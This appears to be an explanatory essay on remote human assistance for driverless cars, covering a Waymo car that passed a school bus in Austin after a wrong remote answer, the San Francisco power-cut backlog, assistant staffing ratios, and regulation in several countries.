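A remote assistant can be wrong even when the vehicle sends its question in time. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo car that met a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The car correctly stopped and sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five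 other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, also passed it, and nobody was hurt.

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would not follow unsafe advice. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, says the Austin incident casts doubt on that claim. The doubt is justified, though the claim may hold for some kinds of advice. A car can reject a suggested path because its sensors show a cyclist there, but rejecting an answer to a question it sent because its software was uncertain is much harder. In Austin, the car had safely stopped before the assistant's answer led it to start moving again.

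In the report, the senator asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. The lack of a licence seems an unlikely explanation, because the assistant worked in Novi, Michigan. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The assistant may have misread the picture, seen a poor one or answered too quickly.

### Who answers, and how many vehicles each person serves

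Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The actual load differs because some vehicles are parked at any given moment and the 70 include a team that deals with collisions and the emergency services.

Waymo has 70 assistants on duty around the clock, which amounts to 11,760 hours of work a week. Its fleet provides over 400,000 rides and drives more than 4 million miles a week, so each hour of an assistant's time covers about 34 rides and 340 miles. Whether assistants are idle or overworked depends on how often the cars send requests for help, which Waymo treats as a trade secret.

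The average time from a car's request to the answer is "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter. This includes the time the assistant takes to look at the pictures and respond, while the table lists only the connection delay. All the table's entries are the companies' statements to the senator or his staff, and nobody has independently confirmed them.

| Company | Where assistants work | Driving licence | One-way delay in milliseconds |
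|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | From the country where they work | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad (medians) |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US, held for at least three years | Not disclosed |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | Usually 100 to 140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | US, except for a few people with a physical disability | 300 to the assistant, 80 back |
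| Nuro | United States | US | 200 |
| Zoox | United States | Required | 333 at worst |

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, although the company reserves the most complex cases for its US staff. The extra tenth of a second of delay from there matters little, because the assistant takes several seconds to answer and the car keeps monitoring the road. Markey's office considers the delay a serious risk, which it would be if the assistants drove the cars remotely. Their knowledge of local traffic rules is a better reason for concern, since drivers can get a Philippine licence without being tested on the rules where the cars operate. Waymo says it trains these assistants in those rules.

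Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Training at Motional takes about 60 days. Waymo tests its assistants separately on each type of request, recertifies them every six months and measures how accurately and quickly they answer. May Mobility's assistants practice on simulations of badly handled requests, which gives them feedback that many reviewers of AI output lack. None of the letters includes the share of answers that were wrong, so it is impossible to tell which of these arrangements works best.

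### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced this check out of caution during its early deployment. The check had worked in smaller power cuts.

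Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that requests for remote assistance rose far above their usual number at about 5 pm. Assistants took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

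Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total doesn't show how many cars waited for an assistant. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this confuses stops with cars. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times.

In the city's account, the problems began earlier than in Waymo's. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo car that was already in the way. Another blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Between about 3 and 8 pm, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Most reports from the public and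 city staff came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because cancelling rides did not clear the cars from the road.

Waymo had some warning of the hotline problem. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers called five times without an effective response, and the company acted only after the mayor sent a text.

The total workload does not explain the backlog. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Even if 7,000 crossings had each required a 30-second answer, the work would have taken 58 hours, or 50 minutes for each of 70 assistants. (Waymo gave the figure of 70 two months later and has not said how many were on duty that evening.) Either many requests arrived at once, or answers took much longer than usual, or only some of the assistants could handle the requests.

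The concentration of requests is probably at least part of the answer. The queueing example for desk reviewers assumed that items arrive independently, whereas a power cut makes hundreds of cars request help with the same problem at once. A waiting car also holds up the traffic behind it. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free them in a particular order. The power cut also affected Waymo's fallback, because some of the company's own facilities lost electricity.

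Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That seems right, because the cars waited as Waymo had designed them to. The company had kept a check from its early days but had not made sure its staff could carry it out for a much larger fleet in a citywide emergency.

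Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. At a city hearing in March 2026, it described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling urgent problems first, but declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond. These changes should help in the next power cut. After an earthquake, however, cars would request help with rubble and damaged bridges, and the assistants could fall behind again. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake.

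In Tempe, Uber's safety driver had only one car to monitor and enough time to act, but she was not watching the road. In San Francisco, Waymo's remote assistants may have been fully attentive, but requests from the cars arrived faster than they could answer them. Extra assistants could have shortened that queue, but they would not have made Uber's driver watch the road. A camera that detects when someone looks away might have saved Herzberg, though it would not have helped the ambulance in San Francisco.

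### Rules for remote staff

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Senator Markey's office. Markey plans a bill that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, connection delay, and reporting. California already has some rules. Zoox says it trains its assistants to meet a regulation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, and Nuro says the department reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. San Francisco wants the state to also require companies to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test those plans with the city.

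A 2021 German law requires a "technical supervisor" for each driverless vehicle, a person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a licensing scheme that makes the operating company, rather than an individual supervisor, responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during journeys without a driver. The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations.

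China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that called for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. At that ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty if its whole fleet were on the road. AutoTechInsight's *Pony.ai reports second-quarter robo-taxi revenue up 691.2% to $12.1 million* reports that the Chinese company had 1,975 robotaxis at the end of June 2026. Pony.ai would also need 659 people on duty to run its whole fleet. Wang Haojun of Pony.ai, quoted by the investor news service LongPort, calls the remote assistance ratio one of the keys to operating on a large scale.

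A fixed ratio of remote staff to vehicles is easy to inspect, but it may require too many people for vehicles that seldom ask for help and too few for a citywide emergency. A limit on waiting times, including during a simulated power cut, would test more directly whether the company has enough staff.

### What regulators cannot see

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their assistants intervene. Motional did disclose that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Without totals, this could mean either that its vehicles need far less help or that they now need help more often with other things.

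Waymo initially claimed confidentiality for the number of stops during the power cut, but released it three weeks later. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) covered the initial refusal. The California commission receives regular reports on stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. San Francisco cannot see how long each stop lasted or where it happened, because Waymo claims confidentiality for those details. The city's own records are incomplete because its staff were busy with the emergency. The commission's data do not show whether a car really needed the assistant, and Waymo says determining that would take an expert review of each stop.

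Crash reports to federal regulators miss failures that cause no crash, such as the wrong answer in Austin. Investigators could reconstruct that failure partly because the school bus carried cameras that film passing vehicles. If an assistant gives a wrong answer where nobody is filming, the company's logs may be the only record. Waymo already checks whether a sample of answers is correct. It could report the share that were wrong, along with the longest waits in its busiest hour, without revealing how its software works.
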